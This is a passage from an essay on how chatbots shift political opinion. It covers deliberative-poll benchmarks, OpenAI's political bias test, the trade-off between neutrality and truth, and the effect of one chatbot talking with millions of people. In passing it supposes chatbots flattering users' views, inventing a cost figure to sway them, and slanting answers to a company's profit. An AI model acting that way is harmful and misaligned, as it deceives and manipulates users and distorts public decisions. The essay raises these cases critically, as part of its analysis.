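Opinions can move in the same direction without getting closer. Suppose equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats rate a proposal, and the Republicans average 3 and the Democrats 7. In a poll, the Republicans rise to 5 and the Democrats stay at 7. After talking to a chatbot, the Republicans rise to 4 and the Democrats to 8. The overall average goes from 5 to 6 both times, but the gap between the parties falls from 4 to 2 in the poll and stays at 4 after the chatbot.

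Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do. The explanation is plausible because a Republican alone with a chatbot can steer the conversation towards whatever interests him, while in a deliberative poll he has to answer a Democrat who objects.

Hewitt and colleagues advise developers against training chatbots to match deliberative polls, even if those polls set the standard. A chatbot could produce the same change of opinion as a poll by quite different means, such as turning people against the savings bond by inventing a figure for its cost. A chatbot might also do better than a poll, perhaps because it has information that the participants lacked, and training would then penalize it for being right. Hewitt and colleagues would rather investigate large differences one at a time, especially any that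 would profit the company behind the chatbot.

The polls are also imperfect guides. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing. The facts also change, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. All the participants were American, and people in other traditions may not see open debate among equals as the best way to form an opinion. Training a chatbot on the polls would also turn them from a check on it into an agenda for it. The chatbot would nudge millions of users towards what a few hundred people concluded after a weekend in Dallas, even though most of the effect on those people's opinions had faded within a year.

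Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because it relies on a fair process and not on anyone's preferred conclusion. That is true of the polls, but for a chatbot the benchmark measures where users' opinions end up, which gives little evidence of whether they could question what they heard. The benchmark is best used as an alarm, so if a chatbot moved opinion sharply against the polls, someone should read the conversations.

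### What would a neutral answer be?

Both companies ask their chatbots to be even-handed about politics, and governments have begun to ask for the same. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered that AI systems bought by the federal government show "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". A few months later OpenAI published a test of political bias in ChatGPT. According to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the test used about 500 questions drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes, with each topic phrased in five political slants, including one that was conservative and emotionally charged.

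OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT expressed political opinions of its own, amplified the user's emotional language or covered only one side. The article criticizes the company for never defining "bias". The test addresses a real danger, because a chatbot that echoes each user's politics could leave the parties as far apart as Hewitt and colleagues found them. But a chatbot could give everyone the same answer, in the same calm tone, and still be unfair to one side. To detect that, the graders need their own idea of what a full answer would include.

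Giving both sides equal space can misrepresent the evidence. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot whether the town should close its main street, and trade fell in twenty of the thirty towns that tried it. Giving her three arguments for the closure and three against would make the evidence look more balanced than it is, but reporting the figures would help the opponents. Neutrality and truth seeking require different answers in this case, and truth seems the better choice.

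Choosing which sides to present, and how to word them, is not neutral. When a town considers closing a street to cars, a list of arguments for and against closure leaves out the resident who would keep the street open and pay for a warden. "Closing the street to cars" and "opening it to people" describe the same plan but favor different sides. Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This is reasonable, but people who reject a consensus usually deny that there is one, so they will dispute when the rule applies.

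A chatbot that isn't neutral in every respect can still be more or less fair. It can give the figures for all thirty towns, identify its value judgements, and mention the warden. The shopkeeper can then argue with its answer, which matters more for free agreement than whether the answer favoured a side.

### One speaker, millions of listeners

Anthropic gives the scale of Claude's conversations as a reason for restraint. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person, such as a canvasser, doing the same. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message, since its way of answering works more like a policy than a single reply.

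Suppose 4,000 residents ask the same chatbot about the street, and a slight slant in its answers moves one in forty of them from no to yes. Those 100 people change the margin of the vote by 200. None of them has suffered significant harm, and the chatbot may not have appealed to guilt or fear. Akbulut and colleagues recognise that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society, and that experiments on one-to-one conversations only partly address this.

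Asking a second chatbot may not help much as a check on the first. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models moved opinions, although participants liked some of them much more than others. This similarity is reassuring if the models were all following sound evidence, but if they shared a mistake, a user who compared two of them would become more confident in it.

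At a town meeting, a florist who knows that a sales figure is wrong can correct it once for everyone. When residents ask a chatbot privately, each has to spot the mistake alone, and the florist doesn't know that her neighbours have been given the wrong figure. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude for information, as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but says this trust should track whether the source is reliable. Users can hardly judge that from their own conversations. Outside researchers could regularly ask the main chatbots the same questions and publish the answers. A council that uses a chatbot could publish the chatbot's instructions and present its main claims at the meeting, where the florist could correct them publicly.
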